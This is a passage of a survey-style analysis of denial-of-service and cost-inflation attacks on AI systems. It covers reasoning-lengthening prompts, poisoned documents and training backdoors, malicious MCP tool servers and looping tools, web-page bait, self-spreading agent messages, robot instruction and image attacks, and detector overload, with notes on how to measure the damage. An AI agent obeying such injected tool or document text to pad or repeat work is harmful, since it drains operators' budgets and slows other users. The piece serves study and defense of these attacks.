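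In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, attack prompts made up 10% of the traffic and used 64.3% of the computing time, which roughly halved the throughput for everyone else. To use that share, each attack request has to take about 16 times as long as an ordinary one. If each took 6.5 times as long, they would use about 42% of the computing time. The simulated damage therefore depends heavily on how short the ordinary requests are.

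### What ThinkTrap did to a running service

ThinkTrap searches for prompts that make a model write for longer, using only the length of the model's outputs. Li and colleagues represent a 20-token prompt as a short list of numbers, adjust the numbers, convert them back into text and keep the changes that lengthen the output. In June and July 2025, they tried this on eight hosted models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. On four of them, a search using 10,000 tokens found a prompt that produced more than 4,000 tokens of output. Searches on the other four used up to 100,000 tokens. The examples they price cost between 2 and 44 cents.

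Outputs were stopped at 4,096 tokens, and their lengths were reported as a share of that maximum, without runs without the attack for comparison, so the results don't give an amplification factor. The attack also worked on Llama 3.2, which doesn't produce separate reasoning, so it isn't limited to reasoning models.

Most of ThinkTrap's prompts worked poorly on other models. Those made for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model usually got fewer than 800 tokens from unrelated models, although they often worked on models trained on the same DeepSeek data. OverThink's puzzles transferred better. Puzzles tuned on o1 made DeepSeek-R1 use 12 times as many reasoning tokens, slightly more than puzzles tuned on DeepSeek-R1 itself did. Any capable model can recognize a puzzle and try to solve it, whereas ThinkTrap's prompts probably rely on quirks that a model acquired in training.

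Li and colleagues tested the effect on a service by running the 8-billion-parameter model on four consumer graphics cards. They sent ten attack prompts a minute and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer. Each prompt took about four minutes of computation, so about 40 were soon running at once. After about 80 prompts, the KV cache for the unfinished answers had filled the cards' memory, and many requests failed. Across their experiments, Li and colleagues report that throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal and delays grew up to 100 times longer.

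The server was small enough that ordinary use might have overloaded it too. It slowed down markedly even when Li and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens. Ten such answers a minute come to only about 43 tokens per second.

A lighter attack on a better-equipped server had less effect. Miao and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model on one data-center GPU with standard serving software. The server received about 20 requests a minute, and a tenth of them were attacks. The average number of requests in progress rose from 2.2 to 17.4, and generation speed fell from 79 to 60 tokens per second. The wait for the first token rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds, which a user wouldn't notice.

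### Poisoned document collections and training data

Many applications search a collection of documents and give the model whatever the search returns. *CODE* (2026) describes an attack that plants contradictions in such a collection so that the model reasons for longer about the search results. The attacker must be able to add documents but doesn't need access to the model or the user's prompt. Contradictions may look less suspicious than a planning puzzle in an encyclopedia article, since real sources often disagree.

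A poisoned document has no effect until a search returns it. In the OverThink experiments on factual questions, the puzzle was always in the text given to the model, so the results show how much longer the model reasons after the document has been retrieved. If a search returns the poisoned page for one question in a hundred, and the model's reasoning on that question becomes 46 times as long, the average across all similar questions rises by only 45%. An attacker would have a larger effect by poisoning a page that searches return for many questions, such as the documentation of a popular programming library.

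Attacks that poison a model's training data do not depend on retrieval. Zhang and colleagues list two, BadReasoner and BadThink, which teach a model to reason excessively whenever a hidden trigger appears in its input.

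## Tools and messages that make an agent take more steps

An agent rereads its whole history at every step, so an attacker can make a run use much more compute by getting the agent to make unnecessary tool calls.

### Why extra steps compound

Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history. Four steps then take 10,000 tokens of reading, and 40 steps take 820,000. Ten times the steps means 82 times the input. In general, if each step adds *k* tokens:

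input tokens over *n* steps = *k* × *n* × (*n* + 1) ÷ 2

Output grows only tenfold in this example, provided the agent writes about the same amount at each step.

Prompt caching makes re-reading cheaper because the provider charges less for text it has already processed. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the four-step run costs as much as 4,600 full-price tokens and the 40-step run as much as 118,000. The longer run then costs 26 times as much as the shorter one, down from 82 times without caching, but it has only ten times as many steps. Providers also delete cached text that goes unused for a while, so a tool that replies slowly enough can make the operator pay full price for the agent's entire history again.

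### A tool server that holds back its result

The 315-fold increase in output from Llama-3.3-70B came from an attack of this kind. Zhou and colleagues took ordinary tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and changed only the text shown to the agent. Each tool keeps its name and function and eventually returns its real result. Until then, it replies that the job is unfinished and another call is needed. Each call must include a long stretch of filler, and the server repeats the request if the agent shortens the filler. The filler counts as output because the model writes the text of its tool calls.

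The attacker needs no access to the model or the user's request. An automated search tries small changes to the server's wording and keeps those that lengthen the runs while the tasks still succeed. Even without the search, hand-written wording made Llama produce 71,032 tokens per request, 87% as many as the optimized wording did. The search made more difference on Qwen-3-32B, where it raised output from 37,425 to 65,273 tokens and the share of runs that were both long and correct from 51.3% to 80.5%.

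The experiment tested six models on 261 requests from ToolBench and 203 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), another set of requests that call for a tool. The table gives the BFCL results.

| Model | Output tokens, clean | Output tokens, attacked | Factor | Tasks solved, clean | Runs long and correct, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 83.8% | 78.2% |
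| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 157 | 68,464 | 436 | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 195 | 77,052 | 395 | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 67,656 | 174 | 88.8% | 83.3% |
| Seed-32B | 950 | 90,298 | 95 | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 770 | 67,585 | 88 | 98.5% | 82.7% |

Mistral Large's factor of 658 is the highest in the study because the model normally writes only 87 tokens. Under attack, it still wrote fewer tokens than any other model.

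Most of the increase comes from longer calls rather than more calls. The attack used about six tool calls per request. If a clean run makes one call, the extra calls account for a factor of six in the Llama result on ToolBench, and the filler accounts for the remaining factor of about 50. Repeating an OverThink puzzle across six tool calls made Llama produce only 2,253 tokens, although that puzzle was designed for retrieved documents.

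These costs leave out the tokens the agent re-reads, because Zhou and colleagues count only output tokens. If Llama's 81,830 tokens came from six calls of equal length, the agent also read about 286,000 tokens of its own earlier calls. If input tokens cost one-fifth as much as output tokens, this re-reading adds 70% to the bill, or 25% with the caching discount assumed above.

The figures apply only to requests for which the agent uses the malicious tool, because the researchers dropped requests that didn't reliably trigger a tool call. If an agent used the tool for one request in 20 and produced 260 tokens for each of the others, its average output would rise to about 4,300 tokens per request, or 17 times normal.

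### Energy, memory and other users' work

Across the models, energy use rose by a factor of about 100 to 560. Token counts predict energy use only roughly. Energy use rose more than output for Llama on ToolBench, but less for Mistral Large on BFCL, where energy use rose 535-fold and output rose 658-fold.

Long runs also filled the KV cache that users of a server share. Its peak use was typically below 1% in clean runs and between 35% and 74% under attack. A separate, harmless job on the same machines slowed by 35% to 66%, depending on the model and test set, and by about half on average. The server was handling 25 agent requests at a time, all under attack. A server with only a few attacked requests among many ordinary ones would probably slow down less.

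### How many tasks still succeed

Zhou and colleagues describe the attack as preserving correctness. Across 12 combinations of model and test set, the share of attacked runs that were both long and correct averaged nine percentage points below the share of tasks solved in clean runs. The gap was smallest for Llama on ToolBench, where the figures were 96.2% for attacked runs and 98.1% for clean runs. That difference is about five requests out of 261 and could easily be chance, so this result supports the description. The gap was largest for Llama-DeepSeek-70B on BFCL, at 76.3% for attacked runs and 95.4% for clean runs.

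The clean percentage is the share of tasks solved, while the attack percentage counts only runs in which the agent made repeated, long tool calls and also solved the task. An agent that skipped the filler and answered correctly would count as a failed attack, so task success under attack was at least 76.3%. The published figures don't show how many tasks the attack caused the model to fail. It could be none, if all the remaining runs were short and correct, or about one in five of the tasks the model normally solves, if they were all wrong.

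Success rates also vary by a few points for other reasons. When the ToolBench requests included an OverThink puzzle, 91.4% of Llama-DeepSeek-70B's runs counted as successful, compared with 86.6% without any attack.

Even on the least favorable reading of the results, the agent completed at least three-quarters of the tasks in every test. Someone who checked only the answers would see a moderate drop in quality and might look for a cause other than an attack.

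### Loops built from plausible tools

A malicious tool can add steps even while giving the agent everything it needs. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) wrote 14 simple tools, spread them over three servers and added them to an agent's ordinary tools. Some prompt the agent for repeated confirmation, some lead it through stages of checking and refinement, and others add side tasks. Each reply includes a request for another call, and the chain eventually returns to a tool the agent has already used. A single call looks harmless because it resembles ordinary careful work, such as checking how a program handles unusual inputs.

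The largest effects were on Qwen-Code, a coding agent in commercial use, which had 44 ordinary tools.

| Model | Tokens, clean | Tokens, attacked | Factor | Seconds, clean | Seconds, attacked | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4 | 82 | 2,260 | 27.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3 | 89 | 925 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4 | 77 | 727 | 9.5 |
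| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9 | 176 | 449 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5 | 222 | 1,580 | 7.1 |

These counts include input as well as output, so they capture the compounding that Zhou and colleagues leave out. GLM-4.6 processed 33.8 million tokens in 925 seconds, about 36,500 per second. No model writes a single response anywhere near that fast, so nearly all of those tokens must have been history it reread. That would also explain why its running time rose only tenfold.

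The averages come from seven programming problems, and a few runs dominate them. On one problem, GLM-4.6 used 971 times its normal number of tokens. The researchers stopped several runs that had used up their budgets without producing an answer. The attack was not task-preserving in those runs, and the measured increase in token use depends partly on when the researchers stopped them, with a generous limit of 1,000 turns per session.

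Lee and colleagues also tested a general-purpose agent with 100 randomly chosen tools alongside the 14 malicious ones. Token use rose by at most 14.6 times. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, most models kept at least 90% of their normal accuracy while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. But on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, three models solved fewer than 10% of the problems. Lee and colleagues suggest that code needs several rounds of checking, and that the tools can divert the agent or spoil a correct solution in each round.

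The test setup may have contributed to the poor programming results. In a related test, the researchers used no malicious tools but applied a method for shortening the models' reasoning, and GLM-4.7 solved only 42.7% of the same HumanEval problems. Current models normally solve most of them.

That method, called NoWait, blocks words such as "wait" and "however" that often begin another round of thought. It didn't stop the loops, because shortening the thinking at each step doesn't reduce the number of steps. DeepSeek-V3.2 still used 15.4 times as many tokens on competition math problems.

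Adding ordinary tools strengthened the attack when GLM-4.7 was tested on GPQA. The model used 6.1 times its normal number of tokens when it had only the malicious tools, and 10.8 times when it also had the 100 ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that ordinary calls between the malicious ones make the repetition harder for the model to detect.

### Requests reworded to need more tools

*Sponge Tool Attack* (Li and Wang, 2026) uses a language model to reword the user's request and leaves the tools unchanged. The new wording keeps the request's meaning but leads the agent to use more tools. The model first learns general strategies from a few sample requests and can then apply them to a new request in one attempt.

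Across six models and 1,775 test questions, the average increase ranged from 1.0 to 3.3 tool calls when the agent could make at most 15. This is a smaller increase than the other attacks cause, but one extra call can be a large part of a short run. In the example with 1,000 tokens per step, going from four steps to five raises the total input from 10,000 to 15,000 tokens. The changes in tool use also came mainly in the middle and later stages of a run, when the agent rereads more history with each call.

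Some runs were much longer than the average. For Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, the share of requests that reached the 15-call limit rose by 26.5 percentage points. With a 40-call limit, the share that reached it rose by 24.2 points, but the average number of calls rose by only 3.6. Both figures can be right only if the requests that newly reached the limit already used about 25 calls each without the attack, or if other requests became shorter. Li and Wang don't give enough detail to tell which happened.

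The rewording changed accuracy by less than three percentage points in tests of two models on four agent frameworks, the software that runs an agent's loop. The agents answered only 41% to 53% of the questions correctly before the attack, so many of the longer runs ended in wrong answers that the rewording did not cause.

Here the attacker controls the request, so the attack mainly suits someone who has a free or flat-rate account or who can alter other people's requests before they reach the agent.

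### Reasoning bait on a web page

*OTora* combines an extra tool call with a hard reasoning problem. Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) plant a short text that leads an agent to open a web page they control. The page contains the problem and an instruction that encourages the agent to reason at length. The instruction stays in the agent's history, so a single visit can slow the rest of the task.

Under attack, a shopping agent running Llama-3.1-70B took 325 seconds per task instead of 30 and wrote 9.7 times as many visible reasoning tokens. It completed 96.1% of its tasks correctly, compared with 95% without the attack. Email and operating-system agents slowed by similar amounts. *OTora* argues in its summary for general readers that delays of several minutes leave a shopping agent "effectively broken", even when it picks the right item.

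The results on delay assume that the agent has already opened the page, which is harder for a realistic attacker to bring about. The researchers got agents to open it 89% to 95% of the time when they had full access to the model's internal values, but 39% to 58% of the time when they had only an ordinary customer's access to two old commercial models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Even after opening the page, an agent doesn't always respond to the bait. For the shopping agent with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the lure to open the page worked 58% of the time and the bait on the page worked 82% of the time, so the whole attack would work on about 48% of tasks.

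The higher success rates may also depend on the exact setup. In a separate comparison of ways to place the lure, the best one worked only 74% of the time on the same shopping agent with Llama-3.1-70B.

### Messages that spread work among agents

When agents can message one another, extra work can spread beyond the first victim. *Mobius Injection* (Liang, 2026) describes a message that makes each recipient do some work and pass on a modified version. The message has no stopping condition, and it can become more complex at each hop, so later agents have more to process. If each recipient forwarded it to two others, one message would lead to 1,023 deliveries after ten rounds.

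Gu and colleagues report that the attack multiplied the number of calls at a single agent by up to 51. In networks of several agents, it multiplied 95th-percentile latency (the response time that 95% of requests stay below) by up to 229. The latency figure describes the slowest requests, not the slowdown a typical user would experience. Neither figure measures how many of the agents' original tasks still succeeded.

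Other attacks on groups of agents aim to stop the work altogether. *CORBA* (2025) describes an instruction that spreads from each agent to its neighbors and keeps them busy with meaningless messages until every agent it can reach is blocked. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes planted text that makes one agent delegate a job to a second, which delegates work back to the first. In CrewAI, a framework for running groups of agents, this loop leaves the first request unanswered and crashes the run, which limits how much work is wasted.

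### Loops that end in failure

Early research on agent loops aimed to make tasks fail. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to make agents repeat an action until they reached their maximum number of steps, or carry out a harmless but irrelevant action. Failure rates exceeded 80% in several tests. Instructions to repeat an action worked best, especially when planted in the user's own request. The researchers chose loops partly because agents often fell into them without any attack.

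An attacker who wants to run up a bill has a reason to let the agent succeed. A failed task is easier to notice than one that succeeds at high cost, and it may also cost less. Li, Mu and colleagues argue that wrong actions often trigger early termination, a refusal or a fallback, any of which ends the extra work. This argument is weaker for systems that automatically retry failed tasks.

Some attacks fall between the two types. The loops that Lee and colleagues studied usually left answers to science questions correct but ruined many programming tasks, even though the malicious tools were the same. Testers therefore can't assume that an attack that left tasks intact in a published experiment will do the same with their own agent.

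### Simulated tools, short tasks and open models

The attacks can't be ranked by severity from their largest published factors. The factor of 658 for the tool server is for output tokens, the 142 for loops is for input and output tokens together, and the 229 for spreading messages is for slow responses. Gu and colleagues warn that such factors are not comparable, because each study uses its own measure and compares against its own normal runs.

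There is also little evidence about the most capable commercial agents. Zhou and colleagues used a simulator for safety, and Lee and colleagues avoided commercial models because looping them could violate the providers' terms of service. Li and Wang tested two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, both small and now old. The Mobius Injection experiments included a wider range of proprietary models. More capable models might recognize pointless calls more often, but they may also follow a tool's instructions more reliably. It isn't clear from the published results which effect is stronger.

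Experiments on short tasks may overstate the amplification factor and understate the number of tokens an attack can add. Each request in the Zhou experiment needed only one tool, so the clean run used very few tokens. Suppose a task normally takes 40 steps and reads 820,000 tokens. If a malicious tool adds 80,000 tokens of filler at the first step, the agent reads that filler again at each of the 39 later steps, which adds about 3.1 million tokens. Total input rises by a factor of only 4.8, but the extra reading is about 11 times the 286,000 tokens estimated for the short task. An agent that regularly replaces old history with a summary would avoid most of this extra reading.

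## Instructions and images that make robots slower

An attacker can slow a robot down by adding movements as well as computation.

### How a VLA model controls a robot

A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A visual encoder converts the images into a form a language model can process. The language model combines them with the instruction, such as "pick up the red block and place it in the bowl". An action decoder turns the result into commands for the arm and gripper.

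Each action is a small movement, so even a simple job can take more than a hundred actions. Many VLA models output actions in batches called action chunks. After the robot carries out a chunk, the model receives new images and the same instruction, then outputs the next chunk. A misleading instruction can therefore affect the robot's movements throughout the run.

If the robot waits while the model computes, the length of a run is:

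run time = *n* × *t* + (*n* ÷ *h*) × *d*

*n* is the number of actions, *t* is the time each action takes, *h* is the number of actions in a chunk, and *d* is the time the model needs to choose a chunk. Suppose a job takes 184 actions of 0.1 seconds each, and the model needs 0.4 seconds to choose each chunk of eight. The run lasts 27.6 seconds. With 282 actions it lasts 42.3 seconds, so the robot finishes 85 jobs an hour instead of 130. If the job still takes 184 actions but the model needs four times as long to choose each chunk, the run doubles to 55.2 seconds.

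Extra actions also drain the battery, wear out the motors and joints, and give the robot more chances to hit something. Extra computing time makes the robot act on old images if it keeps moving while it waits. *VLALagBench* (2026) uses both idle time and outdated images to predict how delay affects success, and it notes that tests in static environments reveal little about this. Objects in those tests stay where the old images show them, unlike objects on a conveyor belt.

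### Instructions edited to add actions

*SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to edit a robot's instructions so that the robot takes more actions. This attacking model can change letters, swap words or add clauses, up to 200 character edits, and needs no access to the VLA model's internal values. The researchers trained it against one VLA model, π0.5, and tested it on that model and five others in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. The six models normally completed 94% of these tasks.

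The action inflation ratio is the number of actions under attack divided by the number in the clean run. The average run grew from 183.7 to 282.3 actions, and the mean ratio was 1.55. The table gives results for LIBERO's four groups of tasks, called suites.

| Suite | Actions, clean | Actions, attacked | Mean ratio | Extra actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 127.0 | 248.0 | 1.95 | 121 |
| Object | 148.5 | 210.0 | 1.44 | 62 |
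| Goal | 104.1 | 263.0 | 2.56 | 159 |
| Long | 355.2 | 408.3 | 1.15 | 53 |

The attack worked best on the Goal suite, possibly because the robot has to rely on the instruction there. The suite's tasks share the same scene and differ in what the robot should do. In the other suites, the scene gives more clues about the task.

GR00T-N1.5 raises the average. Its runs on Spatial went from 133.7 to 514.7 actions, and its overall ratio was 2.07, compared with a mean of 1.44 for the other five models. Some combinations showed almost no effect. X-VLA's runs on Object became 1% shorter, and GR00T's runs on Long became 1% longer. Each of these figures comes from only 15 runs (three tasks, five times each), so a few unusual runs could change them noticeably.

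Wu and colleagues' description of the edits as small and plausible fits their other attacks better than the one that adds actions. That attack needed an average of 122 character edits, while one trained to make tasks fail needed 13. The instruction about the red block is 46 characters long, so 122 edits would amount to adding a sentence or two, which anyone reading the instruction would probably notice.

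The training also added little to the slowdown. GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model with the same editing tools and no training for the attack, reached a ratio of 1.37 on π0.5, compared with 1.38 for the trained attacker. But averaged over the study's three kinds of attack, the trained attackers made 55% fewer edits than GPT-5 mini.

### Failed runs may explain much of the increase

Wu and colleagues give no success rates for the runs with added actions. A robot that can't complete its task may keep moving until it reaches the step limit, so a failed run can look like a very slow one. The attacker's training reward grew with the number of extra actions whether or not the robot succeeded, so the attacker could earn a high reward by making the robot fail.

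The step limit isn't given either, but GR00T's average of 514.7 means the limit was at least 515 on Spatial. Assuming a limit of 520 on every suite, the Goal average would be the reported 263 actions if 38% of runs reached the limit and the rest were as short as clean runs. The table gives the same calculation for each suite, next to the drop in success that the separate failure attack caused.

| Suite | Share of runs at the limit that would explain the whole increase | Drop in success under the failure attack |
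|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 31% | 8.9 points |
| Object | 17% | 8.9 points |
| Goal | 38% | 48.9 points |
| Long | 32% | 15.5 points |

On Goal, failures could easily account for the entire increase, since the failure attack stopped an even larger share of runs from succeeding. For failures to account for the entire increase on the other three suites, the attack that added actions would have to cause about two to three and a half times as many as the failure attack did. That is possible, because it made nine times as many edits, but more likely, some of those robots took a longer route and still finished.

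A step limit would also help explain the low ratio on Long. Clean runs there averaged 355 actions, so a limit of 520 would cap the ratio at 1.46. The measured ratio of 1.15 is therefore weak evidence that long tasks resist the attack.

A fairer test would count only tasks that the robot completed both with and without the attack, or use a path-weighted score, which gives less credit for a success that took a longer route. It would also need a physical robot, because all of these runs took place in simulation and the extra battery use and wear are inferred from the number of actions.

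The simulator counted collisions, excessive force and similar violations. In clean runs, it recorded an average of 272 violations on Goal and 913 on Long, where runs were 3.4 times as long. But it recorded 685 on Object, where runs were only 1.4 times as long as on Goal, so the risk depends on the task as well as the number of actions.

### Attacks that stop a robot

*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) slightly alters camera images so that a VLA model outputs a command to stop or do nothing. The altered images worked 76.2% of the time on average across three models, from 59.8% on π0 to 95.4% on OpenVLA. The same image works with many instructions. The attacker needs full access to the model's internal values to make the image, and must be able to alter what the camera sends to the model to use it.

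A frozen robot takes fewer actions than a working one, so the action inflation ratio would not reveal the attack and could even fall below one. The attack would show up in a count of completed tasks, but someone watching the robot might not notice it because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a frozen robot looks like one that is on standby or has finished its job.

Altered images are better suited to freezing a robot than to slowing it. When a robot moves, its camera's view changes and the alteration soon stops working. A frozen robot's view stays the same, so the alteration keeps working. To make a robot add movements, an attacker would need an alteration that works even as the view changes.

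False safety warnings can also stop a robot. Gu and colleagues describe Semantic-DoS, an attack that feeds a short phrase of one to five tokens into the robot's audio input. The phrase raises a plausible safety concern, so the robot halts, as its designers intended. The attack worked up to 98.3% of the time.

Suppose a job takes 20 seconds, one job in ten triggers a false halt, and someone needs two minutes to restart the robot. The average job then takes 32 seconds, or 1.6 times as long. That is close to the mean ratio in the SABER tests, but here the robot takes no extra actions.

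### Signs and reflections that lengthen a decision

Some robots and driving systems use a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a decision. Han, Wu and Chen slowed such models with text on a printed sign (*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, 2026). The text contains a hypothetical dilemma that doesn't match the scene and a request for a reasoned answer, so the model goes back and forth between the sign and what the camera shows.

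The researchers tested the sign with a camera mounted on a small robotic vehicle in an office. Kimi-VL took 4.74 times as long to make decisions, and the other two models took slightly more than twice as long. In a separate test on road photographs, random text had almost no effect, so extra words alone don't explain the delay. The researchers also added puzzles to the photographs from OverThink, an attack that hides puzzles in retrieved text. These barely slowed two of the models but made the third, Gemma3, 2.4 to 3.8 times slower.

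The largest slowdown in the study, a factor of 16.75 for Gemma3, comes from 100 photographs. On a set of 3,000, no sign slowed that model by a factor of more than 6.96 on average. Han and colleagues report rare but severe outliers, which can dominate an average over a small set.

The models were also slow to begin with. In one example, a decision took 8.2 seconds with random text and 47.7 seconds with the attack. A car at 50 kilometers an hour covers 114 meters in 8.2 seconds, so a model this slow couldn't control the brakes even without an attack. It could plan a route or advise a faster system, and the harm from a delay would then depend on what the faster system does while it waits.

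An attacker who can tamper with training data can use reflections instead of a sign. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added faint reflections to 10% of the images used to train two models that answer questions about driving scenes. They also put a long, irrelevant passage before the correct answers to questions about those altered images. The models learned to produce the passage when given an image with such a reflection.

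The backdoor was unreliable. It worked on 0% to 46% of the images with a reflection, depending on the model, the reflected object and the type of passage. In one case, the average answer grew by 29%, from 176.7 to 228.8 words. The passage appeared in only 28% of those answers, so if the others were of normal length, the affected answers were about twice as long as usual. In the published examples, the model still gives the correct answer, but only after the irrelevant passage, so a system that cuts off long answers could lose it.

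Gu and colleagues say that this backdoor is the only attack in their survey's section on robots and other physical systems with a measured increase in computation. But its main measure was answer length. The sign experiment measured time, but it counted a slowdown as a success whether or not the decision changed, and the vehicle didn't carry out a task. None of these studies, including SABER, reports time or energy for successful robot runs alone.

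### False objects that overload a detector

Many robots and cars use a separate object detector, which draws a box around each object in the camera image. The detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for the same object, so a filtering stage called non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides NMS into four steps: discarding boxes with low confidence scores, sorting the rest by score, calculating how much each pair overlaps, and removing the duplicates.

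The third step is the weak point because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of boxes. An attacker alters the image so that the detector proposes thousands of false objects, each with a high enough score to survive the first step. Groundswell, an attack that Gu and colleagues describe, raised the number of boxes entering the filter from 101 to about 19,000, which increased the number of possible pairs from about 5,000 to 180 million.

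Total processing time rose much less, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, because the rest of the detector takes the same time as before and a graphics processor can compare many pairs at once. The detector also found only 18% of the real objects it had found before the attack. Under a milder version of the attack, it still found 64% of them and took 24.0 milliseconds, 1.6 times the normal time.

In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis and colleagues re-examined four attacks of this kind and concluded that they "are just fantasy" in their current form. Using a method they call EVADE, they tested 15 versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, and seven kinds of hardware. Attacks built for one YOLO version did not work on others, or on other sizes of the same version, so an attacker would have to know exactly which detector a robot uses. Two of the attacks rely on a single pattern that is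 supposed to work on any image, but the patterns failed on new datasets, even when the old and new datasets both contained driving scenes. Each of three defenses removed the attacks' effect on the number of boxes.

Gu and colleagues accept much of this but object to how the study measured success. The study counted the boxes that leave the filter, but the filter's work depends on how many enter it. One of the three defenses lowered the maximum number of boxes in the output from 300 to 10, and the count under attack fell from 152–300 to 6–8. The software applies this maximum after the filter finishes, so the lower count doesn't show that the filter did less work. The cap does reduce the load on the next stage, but it could also discard real cars and pedestrians on a busy street, a risk that *Overload* raises about strict limits on the number of objects.

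The conclusion about hardware is also indirect, because Monteuuis and colleagues timed the filter on artificial sets of boxes rather than timing every attack on every device. They compared the results with time limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds. No attack could produce enough boxes to exceed those limits on graphics processors, but on ordinary processors the outcome depended on how many boxes the detector can pass to the filter. YOLOv5 allows 25,000, enough for a delay of two seconds, while YOLOv8 allows 8,000, which keeps the delay below half a second.

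The study's strongest finding is that the attacks don't transfer. An attack that creates thousands of separate false objects should leave many boxes in the output, so a low count is fairly good evidence that the attack failed on the new detector. However, the tests covered only one family of detectors and left out DetStorm, an attack that projects patterns into a real scene and reportedly caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds.

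Newer detectors often have no NMS stage, but false objects can still slow the system. In *TrackFlood* (2026), Gu and colleagues found that the extra work moves to the tracker, the program that follows each object from one image to the next. The detector's own time changed by no more than 1% in their tests. Small changes to the images increased the total time by 9% to 47% with one common tracker. Much stronger changes made a system with a different tracker up to 13.5 times slower. An earlier attack, SlowTrack, had already overloaded trackers behind older detectors.

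## Why success rates miss the damage, and what to record instead

Most agent tests report a success rate, the share of tasks completed correctly. A slowdown attack can leave that figure almost unchanged, so testers also need to record the resources each run used.

### A correct result can come from a wasteful run

A success rate counts each run only as a pass or a fail. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that for agents that operate a browser or a desktop, a script commonly decides which by checking a web address, a field on a page or the machine's final state. The result is the same whether the agent took ten steps or a thousand.

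Graders usually ignore the steps an agent took, even when they include obvious waste. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. In the more expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files, which testing the finished code doesn't reveal. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then stopped rising.

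Checking the end state can also make an attack look more destructive than it was. When Dong and colleagues audited 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures, they found 16 in which the agent had done the task and 7 in which the task was broken. If an attack makes an agent do a task in an unusual way, the checking script may reject a valid result. A drop of a few points in the success rate is therefore a reason to read the logs.

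### Step limits and missing runs

Suppose an attack stretches a task from 10 steps to 60. With a limit of 100 steps, the agent still finishes and the test records a success. With a limit of 50, the agent runs out of steps and the test records a failure, but the success rate doesn't show that wasted steps caused it.

Many runs that fail without an attack are also slow or wasteful. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined 56 failures on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research from its code. In 14 of them, the agent ran out of time while trying one failed fix after another. In three more, a slow process used up the time. All 56 failures received the same score, so the researchers had to read the logs to find these causes.

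Runs that stop early may also have no recorded cost. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, had to work out the cost of some Claude Code runs from the request log because those runs stopped before reporting their usage. A test that skips such runs could leave out the ones an attack affected most.

Averaging token use over successful runs alone also misses some of the damage. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi-K2. The researchers suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognize a task they can't solve and stop.

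Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, include the failures by using this measure:

cost per successful run = total cost of all runs ÷ number of successful runs

If 90 runs succeed at 10 cents each and 10 fail at $2 each, the average successful run costs 10 cents, but the operator pays $29 in total, or about 32 cents per completed task. Cost per completed task is undefined if every run fails, so testers should also report the total cost.

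### Why the median doesn't move

An attack may affect only a few tasks, such as those that use a malicious tool. Suppose 100 tasks normally use 5,000 tokens each. Under attack, 5 of them use 200,000 tokens each and the other 95 are unchanged, but the agent still completes all 100.

| Measure | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 100% |
| Median tokens | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| p95 tokens | 5,000 | 5,000 |
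| p99 tokens | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| Mean tokens | 5,000 | 14,750 |
| Total tokens | 500,000 | 1,475,000 |

The bill nearly triples, but the success rate, the median and the 95th percentile (p95) don't change. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting the median and a tail value such as p95 for response times. Here p95 is the 95th-smallest value, which comes from the last unaffected run. One more affected run would raise it to 200,000.

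The mean shows the increase but not how it is distributed across tasks. It would also be 14,750 if every task used 14,750 tokens, and the operator would then look for a different cause. Reporting the mean, median and p99 together distinguishes the two cases.

A single run with high token use is weak evidence of an attack, because token use varies a lot even without one. Bai and colleagues found that total tokens differed by up to 30 times between runs on the same task, though the highest total in four runs was typically about twice the lowest. Testers therefore need repeated attack-free runs for comparison.

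### What to record beside success

No single measure covers every kind of waste.

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of each kind | Work done by the language model | Waiting, tool fees and robot movements |
| Steps | Turns of the agent's loop | Steps that have become much longer |
| Tool calls | Use of outside software | Long text inside a call, and background work that the call starts |
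| Elapsed time | Delay for the user | Extra work done in parallel, and the cause of the delay |
| Energy | Electricity use or battery drain | Fees, and delays during which little hardware is active |
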